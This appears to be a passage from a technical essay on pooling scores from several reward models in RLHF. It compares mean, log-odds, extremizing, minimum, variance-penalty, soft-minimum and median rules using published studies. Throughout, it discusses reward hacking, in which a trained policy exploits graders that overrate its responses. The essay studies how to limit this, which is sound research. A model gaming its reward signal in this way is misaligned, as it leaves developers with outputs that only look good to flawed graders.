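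Reward models are trained with the logarithmic score, so the matching pool under the theorem is the mean of their raw scores. The theorem's guarantee only compares the pool with an expert picked at random, so a pool can meet it and still be far from the truth. We also can't use the theorem to predict which pool will have the better Brier score on real questions, where the logarithmic pool sometimes does better.

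Neyman and Roughgarden suggest treating the choice as a judgment about extreme probabilities. The forecasts 0.01 and 0.001 are very different under the logarithmic score but nearly the same under the Brier score. A developer who doubts that a grader can distinguish 0.01 from 0.001 has a reason to prefer the linear pool, even though the grader was trained on the logarithmic score.

### Independent evidence and the multiplicative pool

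Like an average of probabilities, the logarithmic pool never exceeds the highest report, even when each grader has separate evidence.

The correct rule for separate evidence follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose all the graders start from the same prior odds, o₀, and grader i then sees evidence that multiplies the odds by Lᵢ. It reports odds of oᵢ = o₀ × Lᵢ. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the true answer is fixed, someone who saw all of them would have odds of o₀ × L₁ × … × Lₘ. Substituting Lᵢ = oᵢ/o₀ gives the *multiplicative pool*:

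pooled odds = (o₁ × … × oₘ) / o₀^(m−1).

The division matters because every report already contains the prior. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, give an example with a prior of 0.8 (odds of 4) and two reports of 8/9 (odds of 8). Each expert's evidence doubles the odds, so the correct odds are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, a probability of 0.94. Multiplying the reported odds gives 64, a probability of 0.985, because it counts the prior twice. The logarithmic pool stays at 8/9, or 0.89.

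Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative pools give the same result whether one individual learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. This condition is a counterpart of external Bayesianity for private evidence.

Summing scores in training applies the same rule to policies. If the reward is the sum of m graders' scores and beta is unchanged, the optimal policy is proportional to π₁(y) × … × πₘ(y) / π₀(y)^(m−1), where πᵢ is the optimal policy for grader i alone and the starting policy π₀ serves as the common prior. Summing therefore treats the graders as independent sources of evidence, while averaging treats them as different readings of the same evidence.

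Averaging log-odds ranks responses the same way as the multiplicative pool when the prior is the same for every response, because the multiplicative pool's log-odds are then m times the mean log-odds, minus a constant. In the running example with a prior of one half, the multiplicative pool raises A to 0.94 and B to 0.89, so A still wins. The mean score therefore picks the right response in best-of-n when the evidence is independent, although its probabilities are too cautious. It also ranks the response with reports of 0.99 and 0.55 above the one with two reports of 0.80, which the linear pool ranked the wrong way round.

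Independence is a strong assumption. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of several tests for one disease. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, a patient who treats the results as independent will update too far. Five reward models trained on the same comparisons are an extreme case, since they have learned mostly the same things.

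Dependence between forecasts can also mean that the pooled probability should be more extreme than the multiplicative rule makes it. Suppose three players are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the first two are asked for the probability that the third holds the king. If neither has it, both say 0.5. The linear and logarithmic pools give 0.5, and the multiplicative pool, with a prior of one third, gives 0.67. The correct answer is 1, because the two reports together show that neither of the first two players has the king. No function of the reported numbers alone can be right in every case of this kind.

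### Extremizing

*Extremizing* multiplies the mean log-odds by a factor d above one, which places it between averaging log-odds and adding them. With a prior of one half, d = 1 gives the logarithmic pool and d = m gives the multiplicative pool, so an intermediate d suits graders whose evidence partly overlaps.

Two papers from 2014 made the practice popular. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, one of them, by Satopää and colleagues, used forecasts by 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized mean of log-odds had the best Brier score of the methods they compared, and even without extremizing, the mean of log-odds beat the average and the median probability. They chose the extremizing factor knowing the outcomes, so the extremized result probably overstates what a forecaster could have achieved at the time.

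*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, by Baron and colleagues, explains why extremizing might help. As summarised in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the reasons are that people compress their probabilities towards the middle of the scale and that each forecaster holds only part of the available information.

Forecasters have since argued over whether the practice deserves to be a default. Some of the evidence comes from 847 resolved yes/no questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. With more weight on recent forecasts, the results were:

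| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Mean log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean log-odds × 2.5 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

The mean of log-odds beat the average on both the logarithmic score and the Brier score, even though the Brier score is the one paired with the linear pool. Extremizing by 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and made the logarithmic score worse, but a smaller factor of 1.5 helped on recent questions. The sceptics replied that some factor will always look good in hindsight unless the forecasts are already perfectly calibrated. They added that the site's users had become much less underconfident after 2020, so a factor fitted to old questions might overshoot on new ones. They seem right, so extremizing is better understood as a correction for a particular group's known underconfidence than as part of a pooling rule.

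Theory suggests a small factor when the person pooling the forecasts knows very little. Chen and colleagues looked for a rule that does well in the worst case, when two experts have independent signals about an underlying state and the person pooling them knows neither the prior nor how the state affects the outcome. They measured loss as the average squared distance from the forecast of an ideal forecaster who knows everything. Their best log-odds rule multiplies each expert's log-odds by 0.585 and adds the results, which is the same as multiplying the mean log-odds by 1.17. Its worst-case loss is 0.0255, compared with 0.0625 for averaging the probabilities, and no rule can get below 0.0234.

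They also show how much this depends on independence. If nothing is assumed about how the experts' signals are related, no rule has a lower worst-case loss than always answering 0.5.

### Tests on language-model forecasters

Language models that forecast real events resemble graders more closely than human forecasters do. Peng and colleagues studied 70 of them on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. They formed 16 overlapping groups, each made up of models that had all answered the same 1,000 or more questions. In each group, they tested whether pairs of weaker models could match the most accurate model. For two of the combining rules, they fitted a coefficient for each model on half the questions and tested on the other half.

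| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs within 5% of it | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Mean log-odds | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Fitted linear pool | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Fitted log-odds pool | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

All figures use the Brier score and cover 1,121 pairs. The two rules perform similarly with equal weights, and neither is better on every measure. The linear pool performs much better with fitted coefficients.

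Much of that lead may come from how the study defined the fitted rules. The linear coefficients didn't have to sum to one, so the rule could lower every forecast at once. If both models forecast 0.5 and both coefficients are 0.4, the pooled forecast is 0.4. The log-odds rule had no constant term, so two forecasts of 0.5 always gave 0.5. On questions where models tend to overestimate the chance of "yes", only the linear rule could correct the bias directly, which makes the comparison between the two rules uneven. A control experiment in the paper found that recalibrating individual models could not generally explain the success of weaker pairs, so combining the forecasts helped too.

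This advantage would not carry over to comparisons between responses. Leaving ties aside, the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A must sum to one, but a linear pool whose coefficients sum to 0.8 would make them sum to 0.8. There is also no general bias towards "yes" to correct if a grader scores each response separately, because swapping the two responses turns every yes into a no.

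Other evidence points the opposite way. Peng and colleagues cite Douven (2026), who found that fitted logistic regressions and neural networks outperformed the classical pooling rules on forecasts from fifteen language models. A logistic regression on the models' log-odds is a fitted logarithmic pool with an added constant.

### What extremizing does to a grader

The evidence for extremizing concerns probabilities that people will read or bet on, and little of it matters for graders. Like any increasing transformation of the pooled score, extremizing doesn't change which response best-of-n selects.

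In training with a KL penalty, extremizing by d has the same effect as dividing beta by d, because scaling the reward and the KL coefficient together preserves the optimal policy (*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, 2026). With beta at 0.1, extremizing by 2.5 is equivalent to lowering beta to 0.04. In the two-response example, this raises A's share from 90% to 99.6%.

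A developer who extremizes the pooled score applies stronger optimisation pressure, and results from forecasting tournaments don't show how much is safe. There was reason to push the pooled forecast closer to 0 or 1 in those tournaments because the human forecasters were underconfident. But training moves a policy toward responses that the graders overrate, and the pooled score for those responses is already too high.

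The same arithmetic applies when a developer sums scores instead of averaging them. Going from one grader to five similar ones that agree multiplies the typical score gap between two responses by about five, which has the same effect as cutting beta to a fifth. If the policy then behaves differently, the cause may be the extra optimization pressure rather than the extra graders.

Extremizing still matters for decisions that use a fixed threshold.

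### One grader's unlimited pull

The most serious objection to averaging scores is that a single grader can move the result by any amount. Suppose one of three graders raises its probability for a response from 0.99 to 0.9999. The linear pool rises by only 0.003, while the mean log-odds rise by 1.54. With beta at 0.1, that rise in the mean log-odds multiplies the odds of the response, relative to any other, by almost five million.

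A sufficiently extreme grader can also outweigh a clear majority. If two graders give a response 0.10 and the third gives it 0.9999, the linear pool is 0.40 and the logarithmic pool is 0.83. Ranking by mean score would place this response above both A and B in the running example.

Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 is informative. It may be very informative when the forecaster has inside knowledge, but the linear pool almost ignores it. If one expert says 10% and a better-informed one says either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, the linear average is about 5% in both cases, while the logarithmic pool gives 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

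Such grounds for certainty are rare for reward models. Human annotators often disagree, and telling a 1% rate of dissent from a 0.01% rate would take a few hundred judgments on similar pairs. Training does little to separate the two rates either, because when the favoured response wins, the loss falls only from 0.0101 at a probability of 0.99 to 0.0001 at 0.9999. The scores for those two probabilities differ by 4.6 points, and the mean counts the whole difference.

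Limiting each grader's score before averaging reduces the problem. If the developer caps every grader's log-odds relative to the reference at 3 in either direction (probabilities of about 0.05 to 0.95), one grader among three cannot move the mean by more than 2. The response with reports of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.9999 then falls from 0.83 to 0.39, below both A and B. The cap also weakens the veto, because a grader that detects a disastrous fault can no longer give a score below −3. A log-sigmoid transformation of each score limits how much a high score can raise the mean but leaves the veto in place.

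## Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement

A cap on each grader's score limits mistaken praise and justified criticism equally. Since optimisation seeks out overrated responses, there is reason to distrust high scores more than low ones. Two rules do this. The *worst-case rule* gives a response the lowest score in the ensemble. The *variance penalty* gives it

mean score − λ × variance of the scores,

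where λ sets the price of disagreement among the graders.

### A floor under the true reward

The lowest score overrates a response only if every grader does, so no single grader has to be reliable on every response. The mean can be too high because of one grader's mistake. If four graders correctly score a response at 0 and a fifth mistakenly gives it 10, the mean is 2 and the lowest score is 0.

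When the condition holds for every response a policy produces, the policy's average true reward is at least as high as its average minimum score. This doesn't quite rule out overoptimisation, although Coste and colleagues say it does. Training could raise the average minimum from −2 to 0 while the average true reward fell from 3 to 1, still above the minimum.

The condition is also hard to meet under a strong search. Suppose five graders make independent errors that are as often positive as negative. All five then overrate one response in 32, so 12,500 candidates would include about 390 such responses. For these responses, taking the minimum still limits the overrating to the smallest of the five errors. If the graders tend to make the same errors, all five overrate many more responses.

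Both rules break the tie in the running example in favour of B. The scores here are log-odds relative to the reference response.

| | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.91 | −0.85 | 1.66 | 0.08 |
| Response B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

With the variance penalty, B scores higher only when λ is above about 0.13. The right λ also depends on the units, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Taking the minimum requires no parameter, but the scores must share a scale and a zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each policy in the ensemble implies a score, beta × log(π/π₀). To give these scores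 a common zero, the method centres each policy's scores for a prompt before taking the minimum.

Under the variance penalty, unlike the minimum, a higher score from one grader can lower the total. If Grader 1 raises its probability for A from 0.90 to 0.95, A's total at λ = 0.5 falls from 0.08 to −0.05. This happens whenever the grader's score is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. Coste and colleagues want something like this effect, because a policy that exploits one faulty grader produces responses that only that grader scores highly. The drawback is that a response can lose to another even when no grader scores the other one higher.

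### The early result

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty on five reward models trained with different random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models in the main results had 44 million. They trained every reward model on the full set of 46,000 prompts, once with clean labels and once with 25% of the labels flipped. The reward models agreed with the labels on 60 to 75% of held-out pairs.

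For best-of-n, the baseline was the average final gold score from optimising one reward model alone. With clean labels, all three rules improved on this baseline by up to about 30%, and none overoptimised. With noisy labels the improvement reached about 75%, but the gold score eventually fell as n increased when the scores were combined by the mean. It did not fall with the minimum or with the variance penalty at λ = 0.5. So with clean labels most of the benefit came from having five models, and taking the minimum or penalising variance made a further difference only when the labels were noisy.

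They also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes many small updates. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a beta of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a beta of 0.2 to do the same, which greatly reduced its final gold score. With noisy labels, the mean did best at a beta of 0.1, ten times the value that suited the cautious rules.

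Disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO trained on the mean with noisy labels, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Coste and colleagues take this as a hint that a policy trained on the mean exploits whichever model overrates a response. They may be right, but a policy penalised for disagreement will reduce it whether or not the disagreement signals error, so the gold scores are better evidence.

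Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, while ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The benefit persisted when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy. Coste and colleagues left open whether the results would hold on other datasets, with larger models, or when developers retrain the reward models during training.

### Later tests

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, tried to replicate the finding with little computation. They trained ten small models on a language model's numerical representations of responses, and varied the task, the language model, and the number and quality of the labels. Averaging the ten models' scores reduced overoptimisation, but by less when only about 5% of the labels were wrong, which agrees with the effect of noise that Coste and colleagues saw. Sun and colleagues tested only averaging,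 so they did not replicate the evidence for taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested ensembles with repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons from the current policy, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again. They used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues, and combined the reward models from successive rounds into an ensemble. Averaging the models' scores gave no significant gain over using the latest model alone. Both averaging and taking the lowest score worked better with larger reward models. This ensemble differs from five copies trained on the same data because its older models were not trained on the newer policy's responses, so their scores may add little to those of the latest model.

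*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested four-member ensembles on a 7-billion-parameter policy, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Taking the minimum score and penalising variance both still led to overoptimisation. Dai and colleagues attribute this to all the members overrating unfamiliar responses together. As evidence, they report that a reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of pairs when the policy's response used only tokens that were plausible given the reward model's training data, and on 58% when the response contained other tokens. They list the KL penalty as a separate method, so the ensembles probably ran without one. If so, their result is close to what Coste and colleagues found for PPO without a KL penalty.

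*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules indirectly on an 8-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4 judged responses from the paper's own method against responses from each alternative. The table gives that method's win percentage minus its loss percentage, so a lower number means a stronger alternative.

| Alternative | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm instructions | Summaries |
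|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 69 | 68 | 56 | 53 |
| One reward model, KL penalty | 48 | 25 | 31 | 39 |
| Mean | 55 | 55 | 41 | 32 |
| Minimum | 33 | 50 | 22 | 38 |
| Variance penalty | 49 | 52 | 28 | 16 |

All three ensemble rules did better than a single reward model on every test set. The minimum beat the mean on three of the four sets, and the variance penalty beat it on all four. But a single model with a KL penalty beat every ensemble rule on harmless dialogue and came close to the minimum on summaries. Since a KL penalty takes far less compute than running several reward models, developers should care most about how ensembles compare with a single model that uses one.

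The least favourable results come from Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a policy of half a billion parameters without a KL penalty and recorded the highest gold score that each method reached. The variance penalty again did slightly better than the ensemble mean, peaking at 1.00 against 0.94, but PPO with a single reward model reached 1.20. Peak scores overrate methods that rise quickly and then collapse, because a developer without a gold model doesn't know when to stop training. The cautious rules are mainly meant to prevent that collapse, which peak scores don't measure.

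Dai, Miao and Wang and their colleagues all proposed rival methods, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Even so, their results make it hard to argue that caution eliminates overoptimisation in general. The narrower finding, that a cautious rule usually beats the mean of the same ensemble, has held up better.

The results may be weak because disagreement is a poor guide to error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. They attributed this partly to the members sharing a base model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues found something similar for summaries in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). Disagreement among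 three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily with the gap between their scores and the gold score, and five models did no better.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), on the other hand, concludes that disagreement reflects meaningful differences in what the members have learned rather than noise. These findings are compatible, because members can learn different preferences and still all be wrong where they agree.

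### The soft minimum

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like three separate inventions. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula, the *soft minimum*:

−beta × log( average over graders of exp(−rᵢ/beta) ).

The derivation imagines an adversary who chooses how much weight to put on each grader and wants the weighted score to be as low as possible. Equal weights are free, and moving away from them costs beta times the KL divergence from equal weights. For m graders, the adversary chooses weights qᵢ to minimise

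q₁r₁ + … + qₘrₘ + beta × KL(q ‖ equal weights).

The solution follows the same steps as the proof of the optimal policy under a KL penalty:

1. Let M be the average of exp(−rᵢ/beta), and let qᵢ* = exp(−rᵢ/beta) / (mM). These weights sum to one.
2. Taking logarithms gives rᵢ = −beta × log(m qᵢ*) − beta × log M.
3. Substituting this into the adversary's objective gives −beta × log M + beta × KL(q ‖ q*).
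4. The divergence is zero when q = q* and positive otherwise, so the lowest value the adversary can reach is −beta × log M, which is the soft minimum.

When beta is very large, the penalty for moving the weights is so high that the adversary barely changes them, and the result is close to the mean. As beta approaches zero, the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, so the result approaches the minimum. The soft minimum is always at least the lowest score and exceeds it by at most beta × log m.

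The variance penalty comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/beta. The first two terms are the mean and −variance/(2 beta), and the later terms depend on the skewness and tails of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the later terms vanish and the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2 beta) is exact.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten graders, eight of which like a suspect response while two object. Suppose the eight each give it 2 and the other two each give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

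| | Soft minimum | Mean − variance/(2 beta) |
|---|---|---|
| Beta very large | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Beta = 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Beta = 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |
| Beta close to 0 | −1.00 | no lower limit |

With beta at 1, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two objectors from 20% to 83%. With beta at 0.2, it gives them practically all the weight. The variance-penalised score is then −2.2, which is below every score in the ensemble, so no weighting of the graders could produce it. In this example, the penalised score falls below every grader's score whenever beta is below 0.3. (Hahami and colleagues divide by m − 1 instead of m when computing the variance, which would make the score −2.6 at a beta of 0.2.)

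Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because skewness and tails are hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71% for five normally distributed scores. But a developer who uses the soft minimum directly doesn't need to estimate any of these terms separately, and the result always stays within the range of the scores. The soft minimum seems the safer choice when beta is small.

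The soft minimum is also a way to pool odds. Averaging scores takes the geometric mean of the graders' odds, while the soft minimum with beta at 1 takes the harmonic mean, which gives low odds more influence. Response A has odds of 9, 4 and 0.43, so its pooled probability falls from 0.71 under the geometric mean to 0.53 under the harmonic mean. Response B stays at 0.67 under both, so it wins under the harmonic mean.

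For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's beta equal to the beta of the KL penalty, though they note that the two can differ. Matching them removes a parameter but gives extreme results at commonly used penalties. With beta at 0.01, as in the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-n experiments. The soft minimum of five graders would then lie within 0.02 of the plain minimum. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for badly calibrated disagreement.

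The same paper also derives an optimistic rule. If exp(r/beta) measures the evidence in favour of a response, as in the Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty, then someone unsure of r should average that evidence over the possible values of r. This gives +beta × log of the average of exp(rᵢ/beta), which is never lower than the mean. In the example with ten graders and beta at 1, it is 1.79. Uncertainty about the reward therefore doesn't justify caution by itself. Caution also requires the premise that something is working against the graders, which describes a policy that searches for their mistakes fairly well.

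### What caution costs

The minimum is a biased estimate of quality. If five graders give unbiased scores with independent, normally distributed noise, their minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the truth. The bias grows with the ensemble, from 0.85 standard deviations for three graders to 1.54 for ten, so adding good graders makes the estimate worse. The soft minimum with a fixed beta avoids this problem because its downward bias levels off as the ensemble grows.

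A bias that was equal for every response would cancel in any comparison. But graders are likely to be noisier on unusual responses, which resemble less of their training data. Suppose a conventional response has a true reward of 1.0 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, while an unusual response has a true reward of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected minimum of five scores is 0.77 for the conventional response and 0.34 for the unusual one, so the worst-case rule tends to reject the better response. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.5, the unusual response would still score higher on average, by 1.10 to 0.98, but with λ = 1 it would score lower.

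The minimum also discards most of the information in the scores. If the noise in the scores is equal, independent and normal, the mean of five scores has 0.20 times the variance of a single score, while the minimum has 0.45 times. Even after correcting for the bias, the minimum of five scores is only about as precise as the mean of two. Hahami and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, and use it to explain why Eisenstein and colleagues sometimes found the minimum worse than the mean.

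A related weakness is that one bad reward model can control the result. The worst-case rule works even when most models overrate a response, as long as one does not, but it fails when a single model wrongly underrates it. If one of five reward models has learned to give numbered lists low scores, it can block every response that contains one, however highly the other four score it.

The minimum's downward bias does have one advantage, which is that it offsets the luck that usually inflates the winning response's score. With 16 equally good candidates and five graders with independent normal noise, a winner picked by mean score typically has its quality overstated by 0.77 standard deviations of a single grader's noise. If the winner is picked by minimum score, that score is typically only 0.08 too low. With 12,500 candidates, the mean overstates the winner's quality by 1.73 and the minimum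 by 1.08. A score closer to the truth helps in deciding whether the winner is good enough to use, but it doesn't improve the choice among candidates. When the noise is equal for all of them, choosing by the mean works better because the mean is more precise.

### Caution as a rule for acting

The objections about bias and lost information treat the combined score as an estimate, but defenders of caution can reply that it was never meant to be one. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where the decision-maker can't settle on a single probability distribution. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theory, a decision-maker facing ambiguity keeps a set of distributions, values each action by its lowest expected utility across the set, and chooses the action with the highest value.

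Response A has probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30. A cautious decision-maker would value a bet that pays a dollar on A at 30 cents, and a bet that pays a dollar against A at 10 cents. These add up to 40 cents, although one of the bets is certain to pay a dollar. The values would be incoherent as probabilities, but they make sense as the prices of someone who doesn't want to depend on any one grader. Evidence that the minimum is a badly calibrated forecast therefore does not refute it as a way to choose.

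This reply addresses the complaint about bias better than the other complaints. A cautious rule still has to produce good choices, and rejecting better responses because they are unusual makes its choices worse. The theory also takes the set of distributions as given, so it provides no way to decide which graders to include, even though one carelessly chosen grader can change every decision.

The theory also doesn't quite support the worst-case rule as Coste and colleagues apply it in training. In the theory, an action is a complete plan, and the decision-maker evaluates the whole plan under one distribution at a time. For a policy, that means computing its average score under each grader and taking the lowest average. The worst-case rule instead takes the lowest score for each response separately. Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often. One grader scores them 3 and 0, and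 another scores them 0 and 3. The policy averages 1.5 under either grader, but the worst-case rule gives both responses a 0, because it assumes that the grader with the lowest score for a response is right about that response.

Zhang and colleagues prove that penalising each response separately is more pessimistic than taking the worst case over whole reward functions. The second approach chooses the policy whose lowest average score from any grader, after the KL penalty, is highest. By the minimax theorem, this policy is also optimal for some fixed weighted mean of the graders' scores. It is therefore a logarithmic pool of the graders' policies, with the least favourable weights.

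Zhang and colleagues used a single reward model and took the worst case over whole reward functions, measuring uncertainty from the model's internal representations. Judges preferred the resulting summaries to those from a variance penalty across three reward models in 77% of comparisons, and preferred the variance penalty's in 20%. For dialogue, the figures were 43% and 30.5%. The method also compares the policy with good reference responses. This probably accounts for much of its advantage on summaries, since the full method beat a version without those responses by 74% to 17%.

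Wang, Liu and Blanchet object to both forms of the worst case, because a policy can score badly under a pessimistic reward function even when no other policy would do better. They propose minimising the worst-case *regret*, which is the gap in score between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward function. In the running example, choosing A risks a regret of 1.47 if Grader 3 is right, because Grader 3 scores B that much higher. Choosing B risks a regret of 1.35 if Grader 1 is right. B still wins, but by only 0.12, whereas the minimum put it ahead by 1.47. Regret also depends only on differences between one grader's own scores, which cancels the arbitrary constants that can distort a minimum.

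In experiments by Wang, Liu and Blanchet, the best version of the regret rule reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 0.79 for a worst-case rule with the same information about uncertainty. Both rules accounted for possible errors in one reward model rather than disagreement among several. The result is evidence that the choice of cautious rule matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much an ensemble would gain from minimising regret.

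## Taking the median or another quantile

A single faulty grader can block a good response under the worst-case rule or push a bad one through under the mean. Rules based on the rank order of the scores guard against both. The *median* is the middle score, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of scores. A *trimmed mean* drops the same number of scores from each end and averages the rest, so trimming two from each end of five scores leaves the median. A *low quantile* is a score near the bottom of the list, such as the second-lowest of five. Lowering the quantile's level from one half to zero moves it from the median to the minimum.

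### How many faulty graders each rule withstands

If two of five graders are arbitrarily wrong, the median still lies within the range of the other three graders' scores. A median above all three correct scores would have at least three scores below it, but the middle score of five has only two. For the same reason, the median can't be below all three.

More generally, the k-th lowest of m scores can exceed every correct score only if at least m − k + 1 graders score too high, and can fall below every correct score only if at least k score too low. The table applies this to five graders. Its last two columns give the chance that enough graders fail if each independently has a 10% chance of a gross error in the direction shown.

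| Rule | Graders needed to push it too high | Graders needed to push it too low | Chance, errors high | Chance, errors low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 41% | 41% |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Second-lowest | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 8% |
| Lowest | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

The second-lowest score keeps most of the minimum's protection against overrating, and it is much harder for one bad grader to drag down. It is also less biased, averaging 0.50 standard deviations below the truth under normal noise, compared with 1.16 for the minimum. All of these figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic for graders trained on the same data.

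When no grader makes gross errors, the median is less precise than the mean. If five graders have the same normal noise, the median of their scores has 0.29 times the variance of a single score, while the mean has 0.20 times.

### The running example

The median gives response A 0.80 and response B 0.65, so it favours A. How strongly Grader 3 dissents doesn't affect the median, and A would still get 0.80 if Grader 3 had given it 0.01. With an odd number of graders, the median probability and the median log-odds come from the same grader because the sigmoid preserves order, so the choice between linear and logarithmic pooling no longer matters.

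The median does need scores with a common zero. If we treat the log-odds in the running example as raw scores and subtract 5 from both of Grader 1's, Grader 1's preferences don't change, but A's median falls from 1.39 to −0.85 while B's stays at 0.62, so B now wins. Eisenstein and colleagues call medians and minimums meaningless when reward models' scores for a prompt are shifted by different constants. To fix this, they add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every model's scores towards the same zero.

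### Quantiles of distributions

Two other methods use the word "quantile" but start from whole distributions rather than from one number per grader.

*Quantile averaging* combines forecasters' distributions by averaging their values at each quantile level, such as 10% or 50%. Suppose two forecasters state normal distributions with variance 1, one with mean 0 and the other with mean 4. The linear pool has two peaks, a mean of 2 and a variance of 5. The quantile average is a single normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. Lichtendahl and colleagues, in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013), show that the two methods always give the same mean and that quantile averaging gives the lower variance. Ranking responses by expected score therefore gives the same order under both methods, and the choice matters only if the developer also cares about the spread.

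The other method needs only one grader. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) built a reward model that predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness. To learn a 10% quantile, training penalizes the prediction by 0.9 for each point a rating falls below it and 0.1 for each point a rating falls above it. The total penalty is lowest when 10% of ratings lie below the prediction. A second network then combines the attributes by quantile averaging, with weights that depend on the prompt.

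The spread in Dorka's model describes how much ratings vary, not how wrong the model may be. A low quantile can indicate that some people would dislike a response, but it doesn't protect against errors in the model's predictions of what people like.

To train a cautious policy, Dorka used all the quantiles rather than a single low one, taking the average of −exp(−λr) across them as the reward. This ranks responses the same way as the soft minimum with beta equal to 1/λ. The resulting policy had higher predicted rewards at the 5% to 25% quantiles than a policy trained on the mean, and about the same average. But the same reward model was used for both training and evaluation, so the experiment could not have detected reward hacking. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better response, the quantile model scored 91.2, against 90.8 for a similar model that predicts a single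 number.

### Evidence from forecasting

Galton preferred the median. Wang and colleagues recount that the median of the 787 guesses came within nine pounds of the ox's weight. Later work has not settled whether the median is better than the mean. A 1992 study by McNees found no significant difference between them, Stock and Watson's results supported the mean, and Agnew's supported the median. Trimmed means look most useful when the forecasts vary widely.

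Ignoring extreme forecasts can also improve calibration. Suppose we add a third grader to the earlier example, in which each grader sees a separate clue that is right 80% of the time and then reports 0.8 or 0.2.

| Clues | Share of cases | Mean | Median | How often the response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good | 26% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 98% |
| Two good, one bad | 24% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 80% |
| One good, two bad | 24% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 20% |
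| Three bad | 26% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2% |

The mean is underconfident in every row, while the median is exactly right when the clues conflict. The median also has the better Brier score, 0.102 against 0.122. But the median is worse for best-of-n, because it can't distinguish a response with three good clues from one with two. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* reports the same advantage in calibration for full distributions, when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

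Jose and colleagues proposed two kinds of trimming in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*. *Exterior trimming* drops the forecasts at both ends and suits an underconfident pool. *Interior trimming* drops the moderate forecasts and suits overconfident forecasters who mostly agree. They found that trimmed pools can outperform the linear pool on data from the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters. A developer would need past outcomes to know which kind to use.

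Reward models may be more like the forecasters in *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, who fit their data too closely and are overconfident. In that paper's theoretical model, prediction intervals from the mean contain the outcome too often, and intervals from the median contain it too rarely. The paper recommends a trimmed mean, which lies between the mean and the median.

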